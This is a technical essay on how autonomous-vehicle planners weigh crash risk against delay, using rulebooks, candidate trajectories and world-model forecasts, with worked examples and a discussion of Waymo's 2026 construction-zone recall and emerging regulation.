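Grading outcomes by severity matters most when every option is bad. A yes-or-no collision rule treats an impact at 3 m/s the same as one at 15 m/s, so it gives the planner no reason to brake once a crash is certain. Censi and colleagues therefore do not rule out any future as infeasible, because a car that is about to crash still has to pick the least harmful action.

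These functions judge one future at a time, but the planner does not know which future will happen. A measure of injury risk has to include both how likely each kind of crash is and how bad it would be:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_k p_k\, s_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of crash type $k$ and $s_k$ is its severity. The choice of severity measure can change the decision. Suppose a pedestrian may step out from in front of the van. One plan has a 3% chance of hitting them at 5 m/s, and a faster plan has a 1% chance of hitting them at 10 m/s. If severity is impact speed, the risks are 0.15 for the slower plan and 0.10 for the faster one, so the faster plan looks better. If severity is the square of impact speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, the risks are 0.75 and 1.00, so the slower plan looks better.

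Censi and colleagues use energy in their example of a harm rule and speed in an experiment. Neither measures injury. The same impact does far more harm to a pedestrian than to a driver wearing a seat belt, and a planner that aims to reduce injuries must also account for that difference.

### Three ways to combine goals

Suppose the planner has two plans for passing the van. In plan A, the vehicle passes immediately, with a 1% probability of a crash and no delay. In plan B, it first waits for the oncoming car to go by, which lowers the probability to 0.1% but adds a 30-second delay. Both probabilities are far too high for a real car, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

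**A hard constraint** on crash probability, which engineers call a chance constraint, rejects every plan above a set limit. A limit of 0.5% rejects plan A and allows plan B. A limit of 2% allows both without favoring the safer one, and a limit of 0.05% rejects both, which leaves the car without a plan.

Hard constraints can also apply to manoeuvres. A system by Han and colleagues, which Manas and colleagues review, looks up the traffic rules for the scene and removes any manoeuvre that would break them. If it detects a no-passing zone, it disables lane changes for overtaking. This approach is easy to understand and check, but if the van has stopped in such a zone, the ego vehicle will wait behind it until the van leaves.

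**A weighted sum** converts everything into one unit and adds it up. With a crash probability $p$, a delay of $d$ seconds and a crash weight $w$, the cost is

$$J = w\,p + d$$

| Crash weight $w$ | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 1 + 30 = 31 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 10 + 30 = 40 | B |

The choice flips where the two costs are equal. Setting $0.01w = 0.001w + 30$ gives $w = 30/0.009$, or about 3,333.

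The weight is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one crash. At a weight of 1,000, the planner treats a crash as no worse than arriving about 17 minutes late. Even at the weight where its choice changes, a crash counts as only about 56 minutes of delay. That might be fair for a scratched bumper, but it is absurd for a death, so a single weight for all crashes makes sense only if they are about equally bad.

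Adding severity can reverse the comparison. Suppose the crash in plan A would be a scrape at 2 m/s, and the crash in plan B would be a following car hitting the stationary ego vehicle at 10 m/s. If severity is the square of the speed, A has a risk of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 and B has a risk of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Plan A is then better on both risk and delay, so no positive weight would make B the better choice.

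Under a **strict priority order**, which mathematicians call lexicographic, the planner compares the plans on the most important goal and considers the next goal only to break a tie. If crash probability comes first, the planner selects B however long the delay is, so no one has to decide how many minutes of delay are equivalent to a crash.

Under strict priority, any reduction in crash risk justifies any delay. The car would wait an hour to lower the crash probability from 0.1% to 0.0999%. A weighted sum that measures delay in seconds would need a crash weight above 3.6 billion to make that choice. Goals further down the list also hardly ever affect the result, because estimated probabilities rarely tie exactly. If a planner estimates a 1% risk from 1,000 random simulated futures per plan, two equally risky plans will often get estimates a few tenths of a percentage point apart, so whether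 the car waits depends on noise.

Many planners mix these methods. NAVSIM, a public benchmark for planners, scores them by multiplying a weighted average of some goals by penalties for others, so a collision can reduce the whole score to zero.

### Ignoring small differences

The usual fix for strict priority is to add a tolerance. If two plans differ in risk by less than a set amount, the planner treats them as tied and compares their delays. With a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, the car no longer waits an hour to reduce risk by 0.0001 points, and it still chooses B over A.

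But comparing plans in pairs this way can go round in a circle. Take a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points and these three plans:

| Plan | Crash probability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.10% | 30 s |
| Creep forward | 0.14% | 20 s |
| Go soon | 0.18% | 10 s |

Creeping forward beats waiting, because their risks count as tied and creeping is quicker. Going soon beats creeping forward for the same reason. But waiting beats going soon, because its risk is 0.08 points lower, which is more than the tolerance. Each plan loses to another, so the result depends on the order in which the program compares them.

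A planner can avoid the circle by finding the safest plan, keeping only the plans within the tolerance of it, and choosing the quickest of those. In this example, it keeps both the waiting plan and the creeping plan, and picks creeping forward. If it had never generated the waiting plan, creeping forward would be the safest option, going soon would fall within the tolerance, and the planner would pick going soon. Leaving out a plan that the planner would not have chosen can therefore make it choose a riskier one.

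Engineers can instead build the tolerance into the rule, as Censi and colleagues do with clearance. Their rule returns 0 for any gap above $C_0$, so gaps of 2 m and 3 m score the same. A crash rule could return 0 for any probability below a threshold. Each plan then has one fixed number, so comparisons between plans cannot be circular. However, the planner ignores any improvement below the threshold, and above it even the smallest difference in crash probability still outranks any delay.

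Whichever version engineers choose, setting the tolerance requires the judgement that strict priority seemed to avoid. In the original example, B is chosen if the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points, and A if it is 1 percentage point.

### Rulebooks

The rulebook that Censi and colleagues propose lets some goals take strict priority over others without requiring a strict order among all of them. It consists of a finite set of rules and a pre-order, a ranking that may contain ties and leave some pairs unranked. If rule A ranks at least as high as rule B, and B at least as high as rule C, then A must rank at least as high as C.

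Ranking the rules also ranks the futures. Future $x$ is at least as good as future $y$ if the following holds:

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, $x$ may be worse than $y$ on some rule only if $x$ is better on a more important one. When the rules form a single list without ties, this is the strict priority order described above, in which any difference counts, however small.

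In the examples in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding a collision outranks using the turn signal correctly, while the safety of property and the safety of animals may have no ranking between them. The paper treats a weighted sum as the case in which all rules have equal rank. Under the 2019 definitions, however, if two rules tie in rank, one future beats another only if it is no worse on either rule and better on at least one. To get a weighted sum, engineers must also merge the two rules into one, for example as $a\,r_1 + b\,r_2$, and pick the weights $a$ and $b$.

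An example from Censi and colleagues closely resembles the van scene. A car approaches an obstacle and has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

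In this example, not getting blocked is the most important rule and path length the least important. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, unranked relative to each other. Under this ordering, stopping is the worst option, and the shorter path across the line ranks above the longer one. Squeezing past and crossing the line have no ranking between them, because squeezing past is better for lane keeping and crossing the line is better for clearance.

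Censi and colleagues consider this gap useful because it would let a regulator fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave manufacturers free to settle the rest. But a car behind a van has to choose a path, so developers must add priorities until the order is complete. In a test of a passing manoeuvre for nuTonomy's research car, ranking lane keeping above clearance produced a path that stayed in the lane but went too close to the stationary vehicle. When the two rules were swapped, the planned path crossed the lane line.

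Developers can refine a rulebook by ranking an unranked pair, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an existing preference. Adding a rule near the top has no such guarantee, so a forgotten safety rule is harder to add than a forgotten comfort rule.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, arranged in a dozen priority groups. They ranked human safety first and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion.

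Even that order may not suit every driving situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and orders the groups differently depending on the driving context. It offers these orders only as baselines.

Ranking safety first also leaves open what counts as safety. In another test, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a crash. With a single rule that minimized the speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting the vehicle there. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those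 caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side of the road.

The planner therefore accepted a faster impact to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues say that this ordering captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules on which Manheim based his argument for provable safety. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports the criticism that those rules focus on not causing accidents rather than on avoiding them altogether. But swerving into a driver who has done nothing wrong is also hard to defend. A rulebook makes the choice visible, but the formalism gives no reason to prefer either option.

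### Waymo's construction-zone recall

Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones suggests that automated vehicles can get their priorities wrong on real roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall covered the 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver.

The filing describes 13 entries. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to the system "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", not recognizing the zone, or both. It also mentions "other events" without describing them, so there may have been more than 13 entries.

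Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The filing that NHTSA received on 17 June said little about the remedy. An amended version of 2 July says the new software recognizes construction zones better, slows down when the car may be in one, and will "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards".

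That wording makes a priority error plausible, but the filing does not show what kind of error it was, and the field for the cause is blank. Waymo does not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars had recognized the zone. Because the filing uses "and/or", all of them may have missed it. Waymo also does not say whether the planner uses weights, a priority order, hard constraints or a learned model.

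Several faults would fit the description. In a weighted sum, the penalty for entering a closed lane may have been too small. In a strict order, a rule about keeping clear of fast traffic may have outranked the rule about closed lanes, so the car would have driven between the cones to gain even a few centimetres of clearance. The planner could also have had sensible priorities but overestimated the danger from another vehicle. If the car never recognized the zone, a rule against entering it would have returned 0, and changing the rule's weight or rank would not have helped.

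### Who sets the goals

Censi and colleagues argue that the priorities for safety and liability should be set by national or global regulation after a public debate, not by engineers. Regulators have begun to set goals for automated cars, but so far in much more general terms.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations approved rules for automated driving systems under two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement would accept one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, doesn't provide for this. The United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 agreement's members of their version on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

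The regulation requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The law firm Sidley quotes the draft of the 1998 version, under which an automated system "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that this omission was deliberate. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and evidence, and on monitoring after approval, than on tests with fixed pass marks.

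The draft regulation also addresses delay by forbidding unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a British proposal to clarify what that means. Under the proposal, a car may wait at an unprotected turn or slow for a traffic light even if others have to adjust their speed. It does not specify how many seconds of waiting a given reduction in risk would justify.

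The UK is adopting a similar standard under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In its June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposes setting the standard at the level of such drivers, which it considers higher than that of the average driver. The consultation closed on 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

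The British draft contains ten principles but does not rank them. One is that cars should obey traffic law, and another is that they should act in time to avoid or reduce harm. These two goals conflict when a car can prevent a crash only by crossing a solid line. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target. It relies instead on behaviour that examiners can assess, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

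A standard of this kind can rule out some weights. With plan A's 1% risk, a driver who passed one van a day would crash three or four times a year, which is clearly not careful driving. But the standard does not settle choices between much smaller risks. Suppose waiting 30 seconds lowers the chance of a crash from two in a million to one in a million. A planner with a crash weight of 5 million values that reduction at 5 seconds and goes, while one with a weight of 50 million values it at 50 seconds and waits. A driver who took either risk once a day would average more than a thousand years between crashes, so an examiner could reasonably call both planners careful and competent.

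## Generating the candidate futures

A planner can apply safety goals only to futures it has generated. Each future combines a candidate trajectory for the ego vehicle with a forecast of what everyone else will do. Designers have full control over the candidates, because the car will drive whichever one the planner picks. The forecast is harder, because other people decide how they move, and some respond to the ego vehicle.

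### Proposing trajectories for the ego vehicle

Planners use four main methods to propose trajectories, and many combine them.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled curves | The road layout, the ego vehicle's state, and a grid of end positions, end speeds and durations | One smooth trajectory for each point on the grid |
| Optimization | A cost function, constraints and a starting guess | One trajectory |
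| Fixed vocabulary | A stored list of trajectories and the current sensor data | A score for every trajectory on the list |
| Diffusion model | Random noise and the current sensor data | As many trajectories as the planner draws |

A planner that samples curves connects the car's current position to many possible end positions, using a formula that keeps the motion smooth. For a sideways shift of $D$ metres over $T$ seconds, a common choice is

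$$y(t) = D\,(10u^3 - 15u^4 + 6u^5), \qquad u = t/T$$

The car starts and ends the shift with no sideways speed or acceleration, and its peak sideways acceleration is about $5.8\,D/T^2$, where $D$ is the sideways distance and $T$ is the duration. To pass the van with 1 m to spare, the car must move 3 m sideways. Over 3 seconds the peak is 1.9 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. Over 2 seconds it is 4.3 m/s², a hard swerve. Combining five sideways distances, four durations and five end speeds gives 100 candidates.

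This method fails when the only workable trajectories lie between grid points. Suppose the grid contains shifts of 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 m, and a car parked across the street leaves room for a shift of at most 2.8 m. Any shift from 2.5 to 2.8 m would clear the van by at least half a metre, but the grid contains none, so the planner stays behind the van. A finer grid helps, but the number of candidates grows quickly. Passing the van requires moving out and then back, and 100 curves for each movement give 10,000 combinations.

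An optimizer isn't tied to a grid. It takes a rough trajectory and changes it in small steps that lower the cost, so it could find a shift of 2.6 m. Its weakness is that it finds the best trajectory near the starting guess, which may be far from the best overall. Let $y$ be the ego vehicle's sideways offset as it draws level with the van, positive towards the oncoming lane, with the cost

$$J(y) = y^2 + 20\,\max(0,\; 3 - |y|)$$

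The first term discourages leaving the middle of the lane, and the second penalizes passing with less than 1 m of clearance. From a starting guess of $y = 0.1$, the optimizer moves away from the kerb to $y = 3$, where the cost is 9. From $y = -0.1$, it moves towards the kerb. If there is only 1 m of room on that side, it stops at $y = -1$, where the cost is 41 and the car would hit the van. Engineers therefore often run the optimizer from several starting guesses, such as the best few sampled curves.

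A fixed vocabulary is a list of trajectories that engineers compile before the car drives. In *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted human-driven trajectories into 256 clusters and used the centre of each as the vocabulary. Their planner, WoTE, adjusts each stored trajectory to the scene before scoring it. This adjustment raised WoTE's score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 84.0 to 85.6 out of 100.

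Even a much longer list omits many possible trajectories. If a car could choose among five accelerations and five steering angles once per second for 4 seconds, it would have $25^4$, or 390,625, possible trajectories. A vocabulary of 16,384 trajectories, among the largest in current use, is about 4% of that number. A list compiled from ordinary driving also contains few emergency manoeuvres, because drivers rarely make them.

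Diffusion models create new trajectories for each scene. During training, engineers add random noise to recorded trajectories and train a network to recover the originals. When the car drives, the network starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the sensor data, until a drivable trajectory remains. Different noise produces different trajectories, so one model can generate both stopping behind the van and passing it. Guan and colleagues warn that a network that outputs a single trajectory may average the two. If half the recorded drivers stayed in lane and half moved 3 m sideways, the average would be a 1.5 m shift, and the car would hit the van's corner.

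Guan and colleagues point out that generated trajectories are hard to rank and can be unsafe even when they look plausible. A model may also fail to generate the manoeuvre the car needs. Suppose it assigns a 2% probability to stopping behind the van, and stopping is the only safe option. The chance that none of 32 independent samples is a stop is $0.98^{32}$, or about 52%. With 150 samples, it is still about 5%.

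None of PDM-Closed's 15 candidates could get past the van, and later results confirm that the number of candidates matters. In *DA-WAM*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of candidates in a learned planner. The planner's NAVSIM score rose from 87.1 with one candidate to 90.8 with eight and 93.7 with 32, then stayed at 93.7 with 64. Despite this plateau, a set of 32 candidates may still omit a manoeuvre the car needs, because an omission in one scene out of a thousand would lower the average score by at most 0.1 points.

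### Forecasting the rest of the scene

The simplest forecasts treat each road user separately. A model predicts one future path, or several paths with probabilities, from the road user's recent motion and the road layout. PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecast is an example.

Combining separate forecasts can produce impossible futures when road users respond to one another. Suppose the courier is on the far pavement and has an even chance of crossing to the van. The oncoming driver brakes if the courier crosses and carries on otherwise. Separate forecasts correctly give the crossing and the braking a 50% chance each. But a planner that multiplies these probabilities gets a 25% chance that the courier crosses in front of a car that doesn't brake and a 25% chance that the driver brakes for nobody, though neither can happen in this example.

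A joint prediction avoids the error by giving probabilities to whole scenes, here 50% for crossing and braking together and 50% for neither. But the number of scenes grows quickly as road users are added. Six road users with three options each have $3^6$, or 729, combinations, so a practical model can include only a few likely ones.

A joint prediction of the other road users can leave out the effect of the ego vehicle's actions. In the van scene, the 6.5-second pass ends in a collision if the oncoming driver keeps to 10 m/s. If the driver starts slowing at 1 m/s² after one second, the oncoming car covers 50 m during the pass instead of 65 m, and the ego vehicle returns to its lane with 5 m to spare. Whether the driver slows depends partly on whether the ego vehicle pulls out.

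Invented figures show what a forecast loses by ignoring this. Suppose that in recordings of similar scenes, 30% of drivers behind a stopped van pulled out. The oncoming driver slowed in 80% of those cases, but in only 10% of the cases where the driver behind the van waited. An unconditioned forecast mixes the two:

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

For every candidate, the planner then uses a 31% chance that the oncoming driver will slow down and let the ego vehicle through. This overestimates the danger of pulling out, because it puts the chance that the driver will keep going at 69% instead of 20%. For waiting, it triples the chance that the driver will slow down.

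A forecast conditioned on the ego vehicle's action gives an 80% chance that the oncoming driver slows if the ego vehicle pulls out and 10% if it waits. Conditioning helps, but the 80% can still mislead because people tend to pull out when the oncoming car is already slowing or its driver flashes the headlights. The figure therefore includes drivers who would have slowed anyway, and fewer might slow if the ego vehicle pulled out without these cues. Recordings also contain very few crashes, so a model can learn that somebody always gives way. Researchers try to remove this bias with neutral world models. A contingency plan has separate continuations for a driver who slows and one who doesn't, so the planner depends less on getting this probability right.

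### What world models predict

World models can forecast a whole scene under a given action. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write such a model as a probability distribution:

$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t,\, a_{t:t+H-1},\, l)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current state, $a_{t:t+H-1}$ is the sequence of actions over the next $H$ steps, and $l$ is an instruction such as "turn left at the junction". Hou and colleagues consider models that depend on the action to be the most important kind for control. A realistic video of the street is of little use for choosing between passing and waiting if it doesn't match the action being considered.

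The state $x$ can take several forms. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts driving world models by whether they predict images, occupied space or internal features.

**Video** preserves visual details such as the colour of a traffic light, but Li and colleagues consider image prediction with diffusion models too slow for use in a moving car. Video can also look right but have the wrong geometry, a problem *HanoiWorld* (2026) describes for models that generate only camera images. A half-metre error in the gap beside the van might not be visible in the video, but it could determine whether the car fits.

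**A bird's-eye-view grid** divides the area around the car into cells, seen from above, and records what each contains. Three-dimensional occupancy grids add height. A planner can check directly whether the ego vehicle's outline overlaps an occupied cell, but training an occupancy model requires expensive 3D labels. *BirdDreams* (2026) presents a model that starts from one camera image and predicts video and a schematic view from above together, including how other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. The video shows the traffic lights, while the view from above gives positions and headings at a fixed scale.

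**Internal features**, also called a latent state, are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself. *MindDrive* (2025) describes two examples. LAW predicts the next features from the current ones and the ego vehicle's action, and World4Drive predicts features for each candidate and uses them to choose a trajectory. These lists can be short, which saves computing time, but an engineer can't tell from them whether the van is in the right place. Guan and colleagues also warn that these predictions can be unreliable in rare situations.

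### One rollout, step by step

A rollout predicts a future one step at a time, with each prediction serving as the input for the next. WoTE's world model predicts a coarse bird's-eye-view grid in which each cell holds a list of learned features. Suppose the ego vehicle is now 15 m behind the van and the oncoming car is 30 m away.

1. A network turns the camera and lidar data into a grid of 8 × 8 cells.
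2. A smaller network turns one candidate, such as pulling out now, into one more list of numbers.
3. The world model takes the 64 cells and the candidate as input. It predicts what all 65 lists will be 2 seconds later.
4. The same world model takes this prediction as input and predicts the lists at 4 seconds.
5. A scoring network reads the current grid and both predicted grids and rates the candidate.

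WoTE does this for all 256 candidates in parallel. The whole process, including processing the sensor data, takes 18.7 milliseconds on the graphics processor Li and colleagues used.

They also tested whether the predicted grids help. On NAVSIM, a version that produced one trajectory without scoring reached 81.0. Scoring candidates from the current grid alone raised this to 83.2, and adding the predicted grids raised it to 85.6. When the model predicted the grid at 4 seconds directly, without the intermediate grids, it reached 84.0, so the intermediate predictions account for most of the gain from adding predicted grids.

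A two-second step can still skip over a crash. If the ego vehicle pulls out at 10 m/s, the two cars close the 30 m between them in 1.5 seconds and collide before the first predicted grid, so the scoring network has to infer the crash from the grids before and after it. The lidar data also cover only a 64 m square around the car, or about 32 m in each direction. At the start of the van scene, the van (40 m away) and the oncoming car (120 m away) would both be outside that square.

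Training such a world model is also difficult because a recording contains only the future that followed the human driver's choice, not those that would have followed the other 255 candidates. Li and colleagues therefore used a traffic simulator to produce a labelled map of the future for each candidate. The world model can learn other drivers' reactions from these maps only if the simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle. If they just repeat their recorded movements, the oncoming driver will not slow in response to the ego vehicle pulling out.

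### The cost of a rollout for every candidate

The number of states that a planner has to predict in each planning cycle is

$$\text{candidates} \times \text{scene variants} \times \text{steps}$$

Scene variants are different forecasts of what other road users will do. For example, an oncoming driver may slow down in one variant but not in another.

| Design | Candidates | Scene variants | Steps | States to predict |
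|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-WAM | 32 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| WoTE | 256 | 1 | 2 | 512 |
| Large vocabulary, separate rollouts | 16,384 | 1 | 40 | 655,360 |
| The same, with three scene variants | 16,384 | 3 | 40 | 1,966,080 |

A planner that replans ten times a second has at most 100 milliseconds per cycle. Even if the design in the last row used all of that time for prediction, it would have about 51 billionths of a second per state.

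Graphics processors handle many candidates at once, so the actual time grows more slowly than these counts. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, timed WoTE on a consumer graphics card. Going from 256 to 1,024 candidates raised the time from 37.0 to 49.2 milliseconds, or 0.016 milliseconds per extra candidate. If that rate held, 16,384 candidates would take about 0.3 seconds with WoTE's usual two steps and about 5 seconds with 40. Three scene variants would bring the 40-step total to about 16 seconds, too long to respond to the oncoming car.

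Wang and colleagues argue that a planner doesn't need a separate rollout for each candidate. Their planner, RFWorld, builds one set of features for the whole scene. During training, a temporary part of the network has to read future maps of the scene out of these features, so they come to contain information about what will happen next. When the car drives, each candidate looks up the features at the places it will pass through. With $N$ candidates, $T$ steps, $L$ grid cells, $d$ numbers per cell and $M$ lookups per step, the computing cost changes roughly as follows:

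$$N\,T\,L^2\,d \quad\longrightarrow\quad L^2\,d + N\,T\,M\,d$$

With 1,024 candidates, 8 steps, 64 cells and an illustrative 4 lookups, the amount of computation falls by a factor of about 900. The measured time fell only from 49.2 to 37.5 milliseconds, probably because both planners spend most of that time processing sensor data. Memory use during training fell from 33.9 to 8.7 gigabytes.

A planner can also save time by discarding most candidates with a quick check and rolling out only the best 32. With three scene variants and 40 steps, that leaves 3,840 states. But the quick check doesn't use a predicted future, and the planner can't choose a manoeuvre that the check has removed.

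### One shared future or one for each candidate

The planner MomWorld also uses one shared future, but predicts it step by step. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MomWorld*, score a fixed vocabulary of 16,384 trajectories, each with 40 steps over 4 seconds, against a single forecast. The forecast consists of a list of numbers $z$ for the scene and a list $p$, called momentum, for how the scene is changing. Every tenth of a second, the model updates both:

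$$p_k = \text{norm}\big(\rho_k (1-g_k)\,p_{k-1} + (1-\rho_k)\,u_k\big), \qquad z_k = z_{k-1} + \Delta t\,\pi(p_k)$$

The network calculates $\rho_k$, the share of the old momentum to keep, and $u_k$, a proposal for new momentum. It also calculates $g_k$. A value close to 1 removes the old momentum when the scene changes abruptly, for example if the oncoming driver suddenly brakes. With $\rho_k = 0.9$ and $g_k = 0$, the updated momentum is 90% old momentum and 10% $u_k$ before norm rescales it. The function $\pi$ turns momentum into a change in the scene, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step.

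The candidate trajectory doesn't appear in either equation, so the forecast is the same whether the ego vehicle pulls out or waits. Song and colleagues argue that the scores can still differ appropriately, because each candidate draws on different parts of the shared forecast. Sharing the forecast also makes the large vocabulary practical by reducing the number of predictions from 655,360 to 40, although each plan still takes 138.9 milliseconds.

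After choosing a trajectory, MomWorld adjusts it with flow matching, a method related to diffusion, starting from the chosen plan instead of noise. The adjustment is at most 2 m in each direction, and a learned factor reduces it further, especially for the first few steps. The planner doesn't score the trajectory again, so a plan that cleared the van by half a metre when scored could end up closer to the van, or even touching it.

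Zhong and colleagues hold that a shared future hides what follows from a particular action, so the scorer falls back on the shape of the trajectory. Their planner, DA-WAM, predicts separate features for each of its 32 candidates. They tested this by changing only the kind of future that the scorer receives. Higher is better in every column:

| Future given to the scorer | Overall | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
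|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.31 | 98.45 | 95.48 | 91.36 |
| One shared future | 92.81 | 99.02 | 96.54 | 88.68 |
| One for each candidate | 93.46 | 98.88 | 96.33 | 90.47 |

Separate futures give the best overall score, but they beat using no future by only 0.15 points, equivalent to 18 of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes going from zero to full marks. Zhong and colleagues leave comparisons over repeated training runs to later work, so chance could explain a difference this small. Separate futures beat the shared future by 0.65 points, but mainly because of progress. The shared future scored higher on both avoiding collisions and time to collision, so the result does little to show that sharing hides danger.

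DA-WAM also predicts only half a second ahead. An oncoming driver would barely have begun to brake by then, so the predictions can show little of how others react to each candidate, which is the reason for predicting a separate future for each one. When Zhong and colleagues trained versions that looked further ahead, the overall score fell. At 2 seconds it was 92.79, lower than with no predicted future at all. One reason may be the lack of training data for alternative futures. DA-WAM learns from the real future only for the candidate closest to what the human driver did. For the other 31, it learns only from an automatic evaluator's scores.

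The tests of MomWorld don't compare shared with separate futures. Song and colleagues added its parts one at a time and tested each version on a harder NAVSIM set with artificially altered scenes. The original planner scored 41.7, the shared forecast raised this to 42.4, and the final adjustment raised it to 42.8. In another test, they removed or disabled single parts of the forecasting model. All eight versions scored between 37.9 and 41.3, lower than the original planner, which has no forecast. The rest of the network may depend on the missing part, so these drops don't measure how much each part contributes. The 0.7-point gain from adding the whole forecast is the better estimate of the forecast's contribution.

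Comparing RFWorld with WoTE is closer to a direct test. With 1,024 candidates each, RFWorld's shared design scores 90.5 and WoTE scores 88.7. But RFWorld scores 88.9 without its world model and its training on future maps, so other differences between the two planners must also affect the result. Within RFWorld, the shared features and the training on future maps together add 1.6 points, while DA-WAM lost 0.5 points with a shared future. The way engineers build a shared future seems to matter at least as much as the choice to use one.

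NAVSIM can't measure the main advantage that separate futures should have, because its other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. In a scene like the van's, the oncoming driver would never slow in response, so a planner would lose points for correctly predicting that a real driver would.

Bench2Drive tests planners on 220 short routes in a closed-loop driving simulator, where the planner's actions change what happens next. MomWorld completed 50% of the routes without a violation and had a driving score of 74.1 out of 100, while DA-WAM completed 25% and scored 59.0. Zhong and colleagues claim the best results on Bench2Drive among learned planners that use cameras, but the comparison by Song and colleagues includes several planners with scores above 85. The difference between MomWorld and DA-WAM doesn't settle the argument about shared futures, because they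 use different networks and candidates. Neither team tested the same planner with both shared and separate futures on Bench2Drive.

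## Learned forecasts that expect safe endings

A learned forecast depends on the recordings it was trained on, and almost none of those end in a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a 2026 preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how this affects forecasts of real accidents. Half a second before impact, the existing world models Vista and GEM predicted the collision in only 9% and 12% of scenes, respectively.

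### How safe recordings distort a forecast

Companies and universities collect driving data with careful drivers and safety operators, who usually brake or steer before a conflict becomes a crash. When a pedestrian steps out in such a recording, the next few seconds nearly always show the car stopping in time or the pedestrian getting across. Training on these recordings biases a model toward predicting safe endings. This is a separate problem from the rarity of crashes, which would leave a model short of examples but not biased, even with a perfect sample of everyday driving.

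Suppose that a certain kind of conflict ends in a crash with probability $p$. Suppose also that a conflict that ends in a crash is $k$ times as likely to enter the training data as one that ends safely. A model that fits the data perfectly then learns a crash probability $p'$ given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 20% and $k$ is 1/100, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0025, and the learned probability is about 0.25%. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way doesn't help, because $k$ stays the same.

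Each recording shows only what happened after the driver's own choice, so the model must also evaluate riskier candidate maneuvers by extrapolating from situations that ended well.

### How the planner's choice changes

In the earlier example, passing the van immediately carries a 1% chance of a crash, while waiting lowers it to 0.1% and costs 30 seconds. With a crash weight of 10,000, the planner waits. If the model has learned crash odds that are 100 times too low, the same planner passes:

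| Crash probabilities used | Cost of passing now | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 1% and 0.1% | 100 + 0 = 100 | 10 + 30 = 40 | Wait |
| Learned: about 0.01% and 0.001% | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.1 + 30 = 30.1 | Pass |

The planner behaves as if the engineers had cut the weight from 10,000 to 100, although they haven't changed it. A hard limit of 0.5% on crash probability, which would otherwise reject the immediate pass, now allows it.

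If the planner knew both learned crash probabilities exactly, a strict priority order would still lead it to wait. In practice, it estimates them from a limited number of generated futures. If the learned crash probability for passing immediately is 0.01% and the planner generates 100 futures of that pass, there is a 99% chance that none of them contains a crash. Both plans then usually have an estimated crash probability of zero, so the planner chooses the quicker one.

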